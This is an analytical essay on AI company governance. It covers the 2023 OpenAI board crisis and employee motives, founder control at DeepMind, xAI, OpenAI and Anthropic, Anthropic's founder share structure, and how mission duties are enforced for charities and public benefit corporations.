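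The threat may have been partly a bluff. Wccftech relays a Business Insider report that current and former employees said most of them had not wanted to work for Microsoft. The directors couldn't know this at the time, and knowing it might not have helped them much, because OpenAI would still have lost about 250 people if only a third of the signatories had left.

Staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares in a tender offer, an offer to purchase shares from many holders at a set price. The price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale could have closed as early as December (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). Shares worth $1 million at the previous valuation of $29 billion would have been worth almost $3 million, ignoring any dilution. Fortune (2023) called the deal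 "as good as dead" without Altman, but it was back on track as soon as he returned (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*).

The directors gave the staff no good reason to accept this loss. They never explained what Altman had been less than candid about, and staff complained in the letter that the board had produced no evidence, PYMNTS reports. Nadella couldn't get a clear answer from the directors either. Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman and could have helped by telling her team so, but according to Toner she would not. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position could decide the outcome.

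This evidence suggests that the staff's ability to leave as a group was decisive, and that Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave effective even against directors who might have accepted OpenAI's collapse. The share sale and the board's silence help explain why so many people signed the letter. Of these factors, the silence was the easiest to avoid. An explanation only had to persuade enough people to keep a laboratory running.

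### Employees and suppliers as "superstakeholders"

The best-developed theory of the episode is in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI law. It adapts the amoral drift of Hart and Zingales, in which scattered shareholders sell out a mission that they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with no scattered shareholders, so the chapter looks for the danger elsewhere:

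1. The founders of both companies expected shareholders to be the main threat to the mission, and limited what shareholders could do.
2. Both companies need scarce researchers and enormous computing power. Start-ups are short of cash, so they pay for these partly in equity.
3. Equity gives employees and suppliers a shareholder's interest in profit.
4. Employees and suppliers can also cripple the company by withdrawing what they provide, which ordinary shareholders cannot do.
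5. The companies' special structures restrain shareholders but not these groups.

The company therefore drifts towards profit no matter how weak its shareholders are. The chapter calls employees and suppliers in this position "superstakeholders". A stakeholder is anyone a company's actions affect, and reformers usually think of employees as stakeholders who need protection from the pursuit of profit.

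The third premise depends on how people are paid. Employees on a fixed salary tend to prefer caution, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and earn nothing extra if it succeeds. Equity gives them a share of the gains, and AI researchers have little to fear from failure because they can easily find other work. To illustrate the sums involved, the chapter cites a rise in OpenAI's valuation from $29 billion to $80 billion. It calls this an increase of nearly 300%, but the correct figure is about 176%. A rise of that size is still a powerful incentive.

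The fifth premise is too strong. A private company has a good deal of influence over when its staff can sell their shares, and OpenAI's staff had rarely had the chance. This gives the company power over its employees, but in practice that power belongs to whoever they believe can arrange the next sale. In November 2023 they evidently believed that was Altman, not the board.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that staff have a motive and the means to push for profit, not that staff did so in this case. Nobody asked OpenAI's employees to choose between a safer policy and a more lucrative one. The chapter "can only speculate" about what went wrong between the board and the staff.

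### Money, loyalty or distrust

The most direct evidence that money motivated employees is an anonymous remark to Business Insider, repeated in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. The employee conceded that Altman was "not the best CEO", but pointed to the "millions and millions of dollars" at stake. Money would also explain why employees threatened to join Microsoft without wanting to go. The move would have cost them much of the value of their shares, which Altman's return would preserve.

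But one candid employee can't speak for all 747 signatories. Some must have joined too recently to have many shares to sell. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, had voted for the dismissal and denied having worried about the equity that weekend. His denial proves little, but a simple financial motive doesn't easily explain his vote.

Many employees plainly liked Altman, and hundreds posted hearts or the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" in support. But a signature is poor evidence of loyalty. Murati signed first, even though in 2022 she had written Altman a long list of complaints about "constant panic" and changing priorities, which she stood by in her testimony.

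In the letter, the employees expressed distrust of the directors, calling them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and saying they lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". This wording can't settle whether they signed to protect their share sale, because people with that motive would hardly have written it down. But it was reasonable to distrust a board that had dismissed a successful chief executive without giving details and was on its third chief executive in three days, so an employee who cared only about the mission could have signed in good faith.

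Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. Once most colleagues had signed, one more signature made almost no difference to the outcome, but not having signed might be awkward if Altman came back. Up to about 250 people signed after the letter had passed 500 signatures. The 97% figure therefore probably overstates the share of employees who wanted Altman back.

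Data on how early employees signed and how many shares they held would help separate these motives, but nobody has published any. The share sale probably explains much of the speed and near-unanimity of the revolt. It is much less clear that employees knowingly chose money over the mission, because the board had not shown them that the mission was at stake.

### Rival accounts of the dismissal

If the directors were defending the mission, their defeat suggests that OpenAI had already drifted from it, but the defeat suggests much less if they were only mishandling a personnel dispute.

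WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, they found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and ruled out product safety, security, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as reasons for the dismissal. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion and had stated their reasons accurately in public, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board commissioned the review and had an interest in moving on, but the findings partly vindicate the old board.

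The former directors' complaints went beyond a clash of personalities. Testifying in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner described a pattern of deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's processes. Field lists OpenAI's safety procedures, Altman's ownership of its start-up fund and the release of ChatGPT among the subjects of the alleged deceit. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

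Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Sutskever's evidence also has weaknesses. He had relied heavily on what Murati told him and had not checked it with the other people named in the memo. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related".

These accounts are more compatible than they look. The directors may have had no particular unsafe product in mind but still concluded that they couldn't supervise safety if they couldn't believe what the chief executive told them. The board said roughly this in a statement that Sunday. On that reading, the dismissal was indirectly about the mission. Outsiders can't tell whether the directors' distrust was justified. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue more harshly, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, that the directors both endangered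 investors and defeated their own purpose.

The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's board could not enforce a decision against its chief executive. It is weaker evidence that the staff or Microsoft would have defeated a decision that was openly about safety, such as delaying a dangerous model.

### What a board would need

Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, and he attributed the rushed process to the directors' inexperience. A better-prepared board would have had its own sources of information, so that its case didn't rest on one executive's memo about what another had said. It would also have had a successor willing to defend the decision in public and an explanation ready to give staff within hours. Lawyers often advise directors to say little about a dismissal. That limits the risk of a lawsuit, but it is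 disastrous when the main risk is that employees will walk out.

Waiting a few weeks would also have helped, because employees would probably have had their money from the share sale by then and less reason to panic. But the directors had only just enough votes, and the longer they waited, the greater the risk that Altman would find out. Sutskever thought that Altman would then have found a way to make the discussions disappear. Preparing Microsoft or the staff carried the same risk, because it meant telling people who might warn Altman. The board kept its plans secret so that it could act, and as a result it had no allies afterwards.

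The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests changing how employees are paid, for example by giving them more shares if the company meets safety goals over three years. It concedes that somebody would have to measure safety, and that some dangers may not appear until long after the shares have been paid out. It also suggests borrowing from socially minded lenders and paying staff and suppliers in cash, but there are probably too few such lenders to finance an AGI organisation. A board also can't simply forbid people to leave, because California law generally does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor.

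Some conditions have changed since 2023. OpenAI now buys computing power from several companies, and its directors have different legal powers. If it goes public, employees will be able to sell shares on an exchange, so dismissing the chief executive might lower the price of their shares but would not cancel their only chance to sell. A staff of several thousand may also be harder to unite over a weekend than 770 people were.

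### Whether staff can defend a mission

The power that employees used against OpenAI's board could in principle protect a mission from management. Google's staff managed this in 2018, when several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

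People who hold equity in a company can still act against their own financial interest. Todor Markov, one of twelve former OpenAI employees who tried to support Musk's lawsuit in 2025, told Fortune that "a large fraction of my life's savings" was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. However, the group was small, and all of its members had already left OpenAI.

Employees who want to defend a mission have a harder task than those who wanted Altman back. They need to know what management is doing, which is difficult if safety decisions are confidential, and to agree that it is wrong. They are also less likely to have a rich company offering to hire them all. If only the most committed leave, the organisation can usually carry on without them. Sutskever told the court that OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up to find ways of controlling very powerful AI, had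 been doing "the most important work for the long term". OpenAI disbanded the team shortly after he left in May 2024.

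## Whether founders can hold an organisation to its mission

When OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back, they trusted a founder over the people whose legal job was to guard the mission. There is a serious argument for this preference, and it is also the argument for founder control, voting power that lets founders decide shareholder votes whatever share of the company they own:

1. Founders believe in the mission more firmly than anyone likely to succeed them.
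2. They keep their power as the organisation grows.
3. Their aims stay the same.
4. The mission outlives them, because they build it into the organisation or choose successors who share it.

If all of this is true, the organisation keeps to its mission for as long as it lasts. Someone who expects AGI within a few years doesn't need the claim about successors, because today's founders would still be in charge when AGI arrived. That makes the argument stronger for AI companies than for most others.

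Nobody has measured whether the founders of AGI organisations believe in their missions more than their likely replacements do, but there are reasons to expect it. Founders usually chose the mission before there was much money in it, and their reputations depend on it. A board that needs someone to run a company of several thousand people will look first at executives who have run one. Anthropic's prospectus describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that public shareholders have to take this claim on faith.

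Strong belief is also dangerous, because a founder who is sure that AGI will go well only in the right hands can easily conclude that the right hands are their own. Staying in power then becomes the goal, which is a form of goal displacement. Two of OpenAI's founders, Sutskever and Brockman, worried about this in September 2017, when the group was negotiating over a for-profit company. In an email that later became public, they told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They wrote that Musk was afraid Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would become an AGI dictator, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become one. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motive.

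### Founders who give up control to grow

Most founders of ordinary start-ups lose power. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. A year later only 40% still held the job, and fewer than a quarter led their company to a stock market listing. Four out of five founders who stepped down did so under pressure.

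Founders tend to lose the top job sooner when their companies succeed. In an earlier study of 202 internet companies, Wasserman found that founders were more likely to be replaced after finishing their first product or raising a new round of money. Once the product is finished, the company needs sales and finance staff, whom a founder with an engineering background may not know how to manage. New investors bring new directors, who can act on doubts about the founder.

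Wasserman argues that most founders have to choose between being rich and being "king". Investors, experienced managers and co-founders all make a company more valuable, but they want a share of the ownership or the decisions in return. A founder who refuses keeps control of a less valuable company. Wasserman later tested this on 6,130 American start-ups, distinguishing between holding the chief executive's job and controlling the board. Each was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. If the effects compound, a company whose founder keeps both is worth 31% to 39% less than one whose founder has given up both.

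Some of that gap probably reflects causation in the other direction, since people have little reason to take control of a struggling company from its founder. Wasserman could advise founders to decide whether they wanted money or control more, but that choice is especially hard for the founder of an AGI organisation. Such a founder wants control to protect the mission, and needs money because working at the cutting edge costs so much.

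Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei all still run the organisations they founded, or in Hassabis's case its successor. This seems to contradict Wasserman, but these four are hardly typical founders. Most of these data also end at the dot-com crash, and founders have become much better at bargaining since then. Investors who are desperate to get into a company don't insist on replacing its chief executive. Even so, a founder who keeps the job may not keep the power to protect the mission.

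### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis has said the sale was a way to get on with research instead of raising money. The founders tried to protect the mission through the terms of the sale. Google agreed that DeepMind's technology would not be used for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee it. In 2019, The Economist's sister magazine *1843* reported that a signed agreement would put any AGI DeepMind built under this board's control.

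Agreeing to an outside board was a major concession by Google, but in practice the board hardly existed. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a single meeting, which Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015, and says that Musk came away thinking the board was a sham. Google never published the names of the board's members. An outside board without a budget, staff or regular meetings depends on the parent company to keep it going, and Google had no reason to do so. Some of the people at the meeting also had other plans, and Musk helped to launch OpenAI a few months later.

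DeepMind's leaders then tried to change the company's legal position. They first hoped to make it a more autonomous company under Alphabet, the holding company Google created in 2015. Later they proposed a structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that no single corporation should control such powerful technology. In 2017 they told staff at a retreat in Scotland that DeepMind would separate from Google. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff the talks were over. According to the Wall Street Journal, a panel of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

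DeepMind's founders made their strongest demands when Google wanted to buy the company, and got promises in return. After the sale, their only leverage was the threat of leaving. Google had reason to take this seriously, since it would have lost a great deal if Hassabis and his best researchers had left. But they would have had to leave behind their software and data, and find someone else to cover losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. OpenAI's staff had a rich company ready to hire them all in 2023, whereas DeepMind's staff already worked for their rich backer.

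In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up progress. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, which builds the Gemini models that Google puts into its search engine and other products. This gave him much more power inside Google in the same years that DeepMind lost its last chance of independence.

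Demis Hassabis has kept DeepMind working on scientific problems with no obvious product. In 2021 it released AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers can look up more than 200 million predictions for free, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. A more conventional manager might have shut such projects down or charged for the results. Shane Legg, another founder, also remains at DeepMind, where he works on AGI and its safety.

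DeepMind has not secured any right to refuse Google's decisions. Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons in 2025, and the terms on which DeepMind's founders sold the company did not prevent this. Hassabis defended the change. He has also told the Guardian that, had it been up to him, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold. He ran the laboratory but did not have the power to make that choice. DeepMind's history is therefore strong evidence against the assumption that a founder who stays in charge keeps enough power to protect the mission. It is weak evidence about whether Hassabis's own aims changed, and on most accounts they have changed less than those of his rivals.

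### Musk and xAI

By contrast, nobody at xAI could overrule Musk, so its changes of direction were his own decisions.

Elon Musk has said that he got involved in AI because he feared what others would do with it, and that he helped to found OpenAI because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take the danger seriously. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and he registered xAI the same month. He later explained that he had put off working on AI until he realised that it would happen with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. He also argued that an AI whose main aim is to understand the universe would be safe, because it would find people interesting and want to keep humanity around. Few safety researchers find this reassuring, since an AI could find people interesting and still treat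 them very badly.

xAI's legal commitment to a public benefit lasted little more than a year. The company gave it up in May 2024 without an announcement, so Musk's own reason for this step isn't known. Later that month xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. The timing makes it tempting to blame the investors, but there is no evidence that they asked for the change, and Anthropic was raising billions as a benefit corporation in the same period. It may have been a matter of convenience. The commitment had cost very little to make and, as it turned out, very little to drop.

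Musk did give reasons for the mergers that followed. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Musk said the two companies' futures were intertwined and that the merger would combine their data, models, computing power, distribution and talent. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company for a reported $250 billion. Musk said that AI would soon need more electricity than the Earth could comfortably supply, and that solar-powered data centres in orbit would become the cheapest way to meet that need.

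Both arguments are commercial and neither is absurd, but each merger also helped Musk in another way. The first gave X's investors, who had done badly, shares in a fast-growing AI company. The second gave xAI, which was losing money quickly, access to the revenue of a profitable rocket business. xAI set out to understand the universe, and it now answers to the rocket company's shareholders, above all Musk, who holds most of the votes.

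Musk's most constant aim in his dealings with AI seems to be controlling it himself. In 2017 he wanted to run OpenAI's planned for-profit company and own a majority of its shares. When the other founders refused, he supported attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his electric car company. In January 2024 he wrote that he would rather build AI outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes, which he said was enough to give him influence while still letting shareholders overturn him. At SpaceX he has never accepted that limit on his control. Musk would probably answer that control is how he protects the mission, but an outsider can't check this, because it would explain every one of his decisions equally well.

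### Altman on profit and equity

Altman's public statements now sound much more like those of an ordinary business leader, but he has nearly always presented the changes as new ways to reach the same goal.

In 2019, soon after OpenAI set up its capped-profit company, Sam Altman told an audience in San Francisco that it had no idea how it would make money. He said the plan was to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn a return for investors. People laughed, though he seems to have been at least half serious. By 2025 he was defending the removal of the cap on the grounds that there would be many successful AGI companies. Advertising is a smaller but clearer example of his position changing. At Harvard in May 2024 he called the combination of advertising and AI uniquely unsettling, and described advertisements as a last resort for OpenAI. In January 2026 OpenAI announced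 that it would test them in ChatGPT. Altman's reason was that a lot of people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it.

This is a decent reason. If AGI is supposed to benefit everyone, people who can't afford a subscription should be able to use it, and someone has to cover the cost. But the head of any other internet company would give the same reason, and it doesn't address his worry in 2024 that users might not be able to trust the answers.

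Altman's position on owning shares himself has changed much less. He told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. He did have small indirect interests through investment funds. A year later he said on a podcast that he had no equity because OpenAI had needed a majority of directors with no financial stake, but that in hindsight it would have been simpler to take some shares, because people kept asking about it. In September 2024 several outlets reported that the board was considering giving him a stake, perhaps as much as 7%. Altman told staff that there were no plans for a giant stake, and he received no stake when the restructuring closed in October 2025. He has invested in other companies that deal with OpenAI, so he isn't indifferent to its commercial success, but he has passed up what would probably have been one of the largest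 fortunes in the world.

Altman's lack of a personal stake in OpenAI didn't keep the organisation's aims fixed, which counts against the view that greed is the main cause of drift. He apparently wanted OpenAI to win, and growth, investors and eventually advertisements all followed from that.

Sam Altman used to criticise founder control. In June 2023 he told Bloomberg that people should not trust any one person with AI, himself included, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him five months later but could not keep him from returning. OpenAI has never adopted founder shares and Altman has no special votes, but in practice his position is more secure than that of most people who have such votes.

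Founders need some freedom to change their aims. A founder who had insisted since 2015 on publishing everything would now be publishing instructions for dangerous systems, and most people would prefer one who had changed their mind. The argument for founder leadership depends on founders keeping the same ultimate goal while adapting how they pursue it. Unfortunately, founders who have changed the goal itself nearly always say that they have changed only their methods.

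### Charisma and succession

Max Weber, whose account of bureaucracy explains some of the changes in growing organisations, also asked what happens to a movement when it loses its founder. In *Economy and Society* he described charismatic authority, in which people obey a leader because they believe he or she has exceptional gifts. His examples were mostly prophets and warlords. Such authority does not depend on rules or a salary, and it lasts only as long as followers keep believing in those gifts.

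A leader's personal authority is unstable, and the followers have the most to lose. They have given up other careers, and they want secure positions and a regular income. So they turn that authority into something permanent, a process that Weber called the routinisation of charisma. The crisis usually comes when the leader has to be replaced. Followers may search for a new leader with the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for the Dalai Lama, or let the old leader name one. The leader's closest staff may choose a successor, or the position may pass down a family. Or people may come to believe that the gift belongs to an office, such as a bishop's, and passes to whoever holds it.

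An heir or an official can carry out the founder's instructions, but can't easily convince everyone that those instructions were wrong, as the founder could. Weber was describing types of authority, not testing a prediction, and a company with customers and contracts can survive a change of leader far more easily than a sect can. Still, his account suggests that a mission can outlive its founder only by turning into rules, offices or inheritance, and other people can take control of all of these.

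The three newspaper families whose special shares inspired Google's founders are a fair test of whether heirs keep control. Two have since sold. The Bancrofts, who held about 64% of the votes in the Wall Street Journal's publisher, accepted Rupert Murdoch's offer in 2007. Several dozen heirs had to decide whether to refuse the offer, which was about 65% above the market price. The Grahams sold the Washington Post to Jeff Bezos for $250 million in 2013 because they no longer thought they could afford to look after it properly. The Ochs-Sulzberger family still controls the New York Times, which has done well.

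Three newspapers don't prove much, and special shares did protect all of them for decades. But the shares only gave the families the power to refuse a sale. The Bancroft heirs had little to do with running their paper, and many of them would rather have had the money.

AGI organisations have lost founders much faster than that. By the end of 2024 only three of OpenAI's eleven founders still worked there, and half of xAI's twelve had left by February 2026, less than three years after it was founded. Anthropic is an exception, as all seven of the co-founders who control it have stayed for nearly six years.

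### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic's founders gained power when the company went public, the opposite of what Wasserman's work would suggest. Immediately before the listing, the company issued a single controlling share, called Class F, to a limited liability company owned by the seven founders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, and holders of ordinary Class A shares, including the public, divide the rest.

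The founders' majority lets them win any general shareholder vote, but it doesn't let them pick most of the board. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its own share class. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if they act together with employees, who have a separate class of share.

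Most founders with special shares have about ten votes per share. This ties control loosely to ownership, because a founder who keeps selling eventually loses the majority. If every other share has one vote, the founder needs a fraction *x* of the company such that 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or just over 9%. Class F removes this tie almost completely. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting the founders' 50.1%. According to Lichtenberg, each founder can give away up to 98% of their own shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted.

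The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F share's votes, so any four of them control it. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders in effect decide the matter. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes go to it too. Seven people who all vote yes or no can't tie, so this rule matters only if someone abstains, the vote has more than two options or a founder has left.

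A founder leaves the group by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and the others can remove a founder for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing. The Class F share ends once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Lichtenberg describes this as fewer than three of the seven founders, but the wording in the Reuters report is "co-founders or their successors". If successors count, the arrangement could last much longer, because the founders may name them. The lists of successors are ranked and confidential, according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026), so the leaders designate their heirs, in Weber's terms, without their followers knowing who the heirs are.

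Even without successors, the share would last a long time. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving each year, the chance that at least three remained would be 90% after ten years and about 50% after twenty. If they left at the rate of OpenAI's founders up to 2024, about 13% a year, the chance after ten years would be a little over 20%.

Even the definition of a founder has varied. Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since it began, and the company has often called him a co-founder, but he is not among the seven and has no part in the Class F vote. Anthropic has not explained why.

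### How little the founders need to own

Anthropic's seven founders own nearly equal stakes of about 240 million shares each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, adds up their holdings in the October filing and gets 1.69 billion shares. The filing didn't give the total number of shares, but it listed 846.8 million shares in a charitable fund as 5% of the total, counting every option and Amazon's convertible notes. The total was therefore about 16.9 billion, of which the founders owned 10% between them, or 1.4% each.

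They have each pledged to give 80% of their shares to charitable causes. One fifth of 10% is 2%.

The final prospectus changes the figures a little. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing, for roughly $280 million. This fits the total of 23,648,646 shares sold by existing holders (Anthropic, 2026), which is exactly seven times 3,378,378. The sales left the founders with between 237 million and 241 million shares each. According to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, so there are about 13.3 billion shares in issue.

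| How the shares are counted | Founders' shares | All shares | Founders' part | After giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October filing, with all options and convertible notes | 1.69 billion | 16.9 billion | 10% | 2.0% |
| The same, plus the shares sold in November | 1.66 billion | 18.4 billion | 9% | 1.8% |
| Final prospectus, shares in issue only | 1.67 billion | 13.3 billion | 12.6% | 2.5% |

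The last row matches the 12.6% in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Whichever count is used, the founders would end up with around 2% of the company and 50.1% of the general vote. If they gave away as much as 98% of their shares, they would own about 0.25% of the company.

Nobody can enforce the pledges, though a founder who breaks one will lose some reputation. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the price on the second day of trading, and keeping the pledge will leave each with about $4 billion. A founder can also give shares away and keep the votes. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for later gifts to charity, and he still votes those shares by agreement with the funds.

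The pledges may do little to weaken the founders' interest in a high share price, despite their supporters' hopes. Someone who has promised $16 billion to causes they care about has a charitable reason to want the shares to go up, which is more respectable than personal gain. Founders who believe the money will save lives might find it harder to accept a costly delay than founders who only want to be rich.

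### How founder-controlled companies perform

Most of the evidence on founder control comes from share prices. In Jay Ritter's figures, technology companies with two classes of share look even better when compared with those with one class, which trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 percentage points over their first three years. But three years is a short period to judge by, because founders can stay in control for decades.

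The advantage of dual-class shares seems to wear off. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class companies over the years after they listed. The dual-class companies started out with higher valuations, but the difference shrank and became a discount about six to nine years after listing. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found that older dual-class companies also became less innovative and less productive than their peers. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US securities regulator, looked at 157 dual-class listings. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had permanent control were worth noticeably less than those whose special shares expired on a set date.

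Companies that adopt an expiry date may differ from the others in many ways, so the date itself may not explain their better results. There are also exceptions to the average. Google's founders still have a majority of the votes 22 years after its listing, and Alphabet's shareholders have done well. But the overall pattern makes sense, because a founder who understood the market very well at 30 may not understand it at 60, and if he still controls the votes, nobody can replace him.

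Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel turned this into a general case against permanent control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They argue that the benefits of a founder's leadership tend to fall over time while the costs rise, and that founders will keep control anyway because they get all of its advantages and bear only part of its cost. In a later paper they focused on controllers who own very little of the company. They reason that if a controller owns a fraction *a* of the company, a decision that reduces its value by *L* costs the controller only *a* × *L*. The decision is therefore attractive to the controller whenever it brings them a private benefit worth more than *a* × *L*.

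A decision that lowered Anthropic's value by $1 billion would now cost its seven founders about $126 million in total. After they have given away 80% of their shares, it would cost them about $25 million. With a smaller stake, they would need to gain less from such a decision for it to be worth making at the other shareholders' expense.

This is a warning for investors, but it could be an advantage for someone who cares about the mission, because *B* might be the founders' satisfaction at having delayed a dangerous model. Founders who own little of the company lose little money by putting the mission, or anything else, ahead of profit. Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument doesn't show which they will do. The share-price studies can't show it either, because a company that gave up profits for a public purpose would look like a badly run one.

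Anthropic offers some evidence that its founders do give things up for the mission. It says in its filing that it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The limits on Mythos Preview are the better example, because the decision about image and video could also have been ordinary business strategy. Many companies stay out of crowded markets to concentrate on what they do best, and selling AI to programmers has turned out to be an excellent business.

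### Protection from investors and checks on founders

Founder control is worth having if investors, rather than the founders, are the main danger to the mission. It stops a hostile bidder from buying Anthropic against the founders' wishes, and it stops a fund that wants faster releases from winning a vote on the schedule. Founder control does not protect the mission from the company's need for customers and computing power, which would be the same whoever had the votes.

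Taking away shareholders' votes harms the mission less than it might seem, because most shareholders would not have used them to defend it. Shareholders are better at stopping incompetence and self-dealing. Meta is one exception. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the vote and could ignore them. According to Reuters, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety. The activists had been right about both the public interest and the company's financial interest.

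A single founder with complete control is the riskiest arrangement, since the mission depends on one person's judgement staying sound for life. A legal commitment can disappear quickly under such control, as one did at xAI. A group is safer. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders would have to change their minds about the mission, and the trustees would still elect most of the board. But the seven are old friends and colleagues, two of them are brother and sister, and most of them work for the chief executive they might one day need to outvote. People with such close ties tend to change their minds together. The rules also discourage dissent, because a founder who resigned in protest, as most of the seven did at OpenAI, could lose their part in the Class F vote, leaving the decision to those who stayed.

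## Legal duties to a mission and who can enforce them

Founders who change their minds about a mission can change the company's direction if they control its votes. A legal duty to the mission restrains them only if someone is able and willing to sue when they neglect it. State attorneys general can sue a charity's directors on the public's behalf, but at a public benefit corporation (PBC), only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit.

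### What a charity's directors must do

Like company directors, a charity's directors have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put other interests ahead of the charity's. In a memorandum signed with the California Attorney General in October 2025, OpenAI accepted that its nonprofit's directors owe these duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. If a decision damaged the mission, the directors can't defend it by pointing out that it made money.

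The public cannot enforce these duties directly; if it could, anyone could sue a charity devoted to humanity. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises the nonprofit, because it works and holds assets there. An attorney general can ask a court to block a transaction, remove directors or make them repay money. Other directors can sometimes sue too, as can donors who attached conditions to their gifts, but most donors can't.

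Charity directors still have a lot of discretion. Courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed judgement about how to pursue a charity's purpose, and OpenAI's purpose is broad enough to allow many such judgements. An attorney general has a much easier case when directors profit personally from a deal or sell the charity's property for less than it is worth.

### What a PBC's directors must do

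The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter imposes a balancing duty on a PBC's directors. But the section that imposes it also frees directors from any duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects that person.

Suppose a PBC that exists to make AI safe releases a model against the advice of its safety staff, and criminals use the model to destroy a hospital's records. The hospital might be able to sue the company for the damage, as it could any other company, but it could not sue the directors for failing to balance profit against safety.

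Shareholders can bring that claim if together they own at least 2% of the company. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. For a company as large as OpenAI, the difference is enormous. The Associated Press (2026) put its value at $852 billion in May, so shareholders would need about $17 billion of shares to sue while it is private, but only $2 million after a listing. At Anthropic, whose shares are already listed, about 24,100 shares would have been enough at the offering price of $83. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could reach the threshold together. (If they sue on the company's behalf, as shareholders usually do in such cases, they must also have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so campaigners can't buy in afterwards.)

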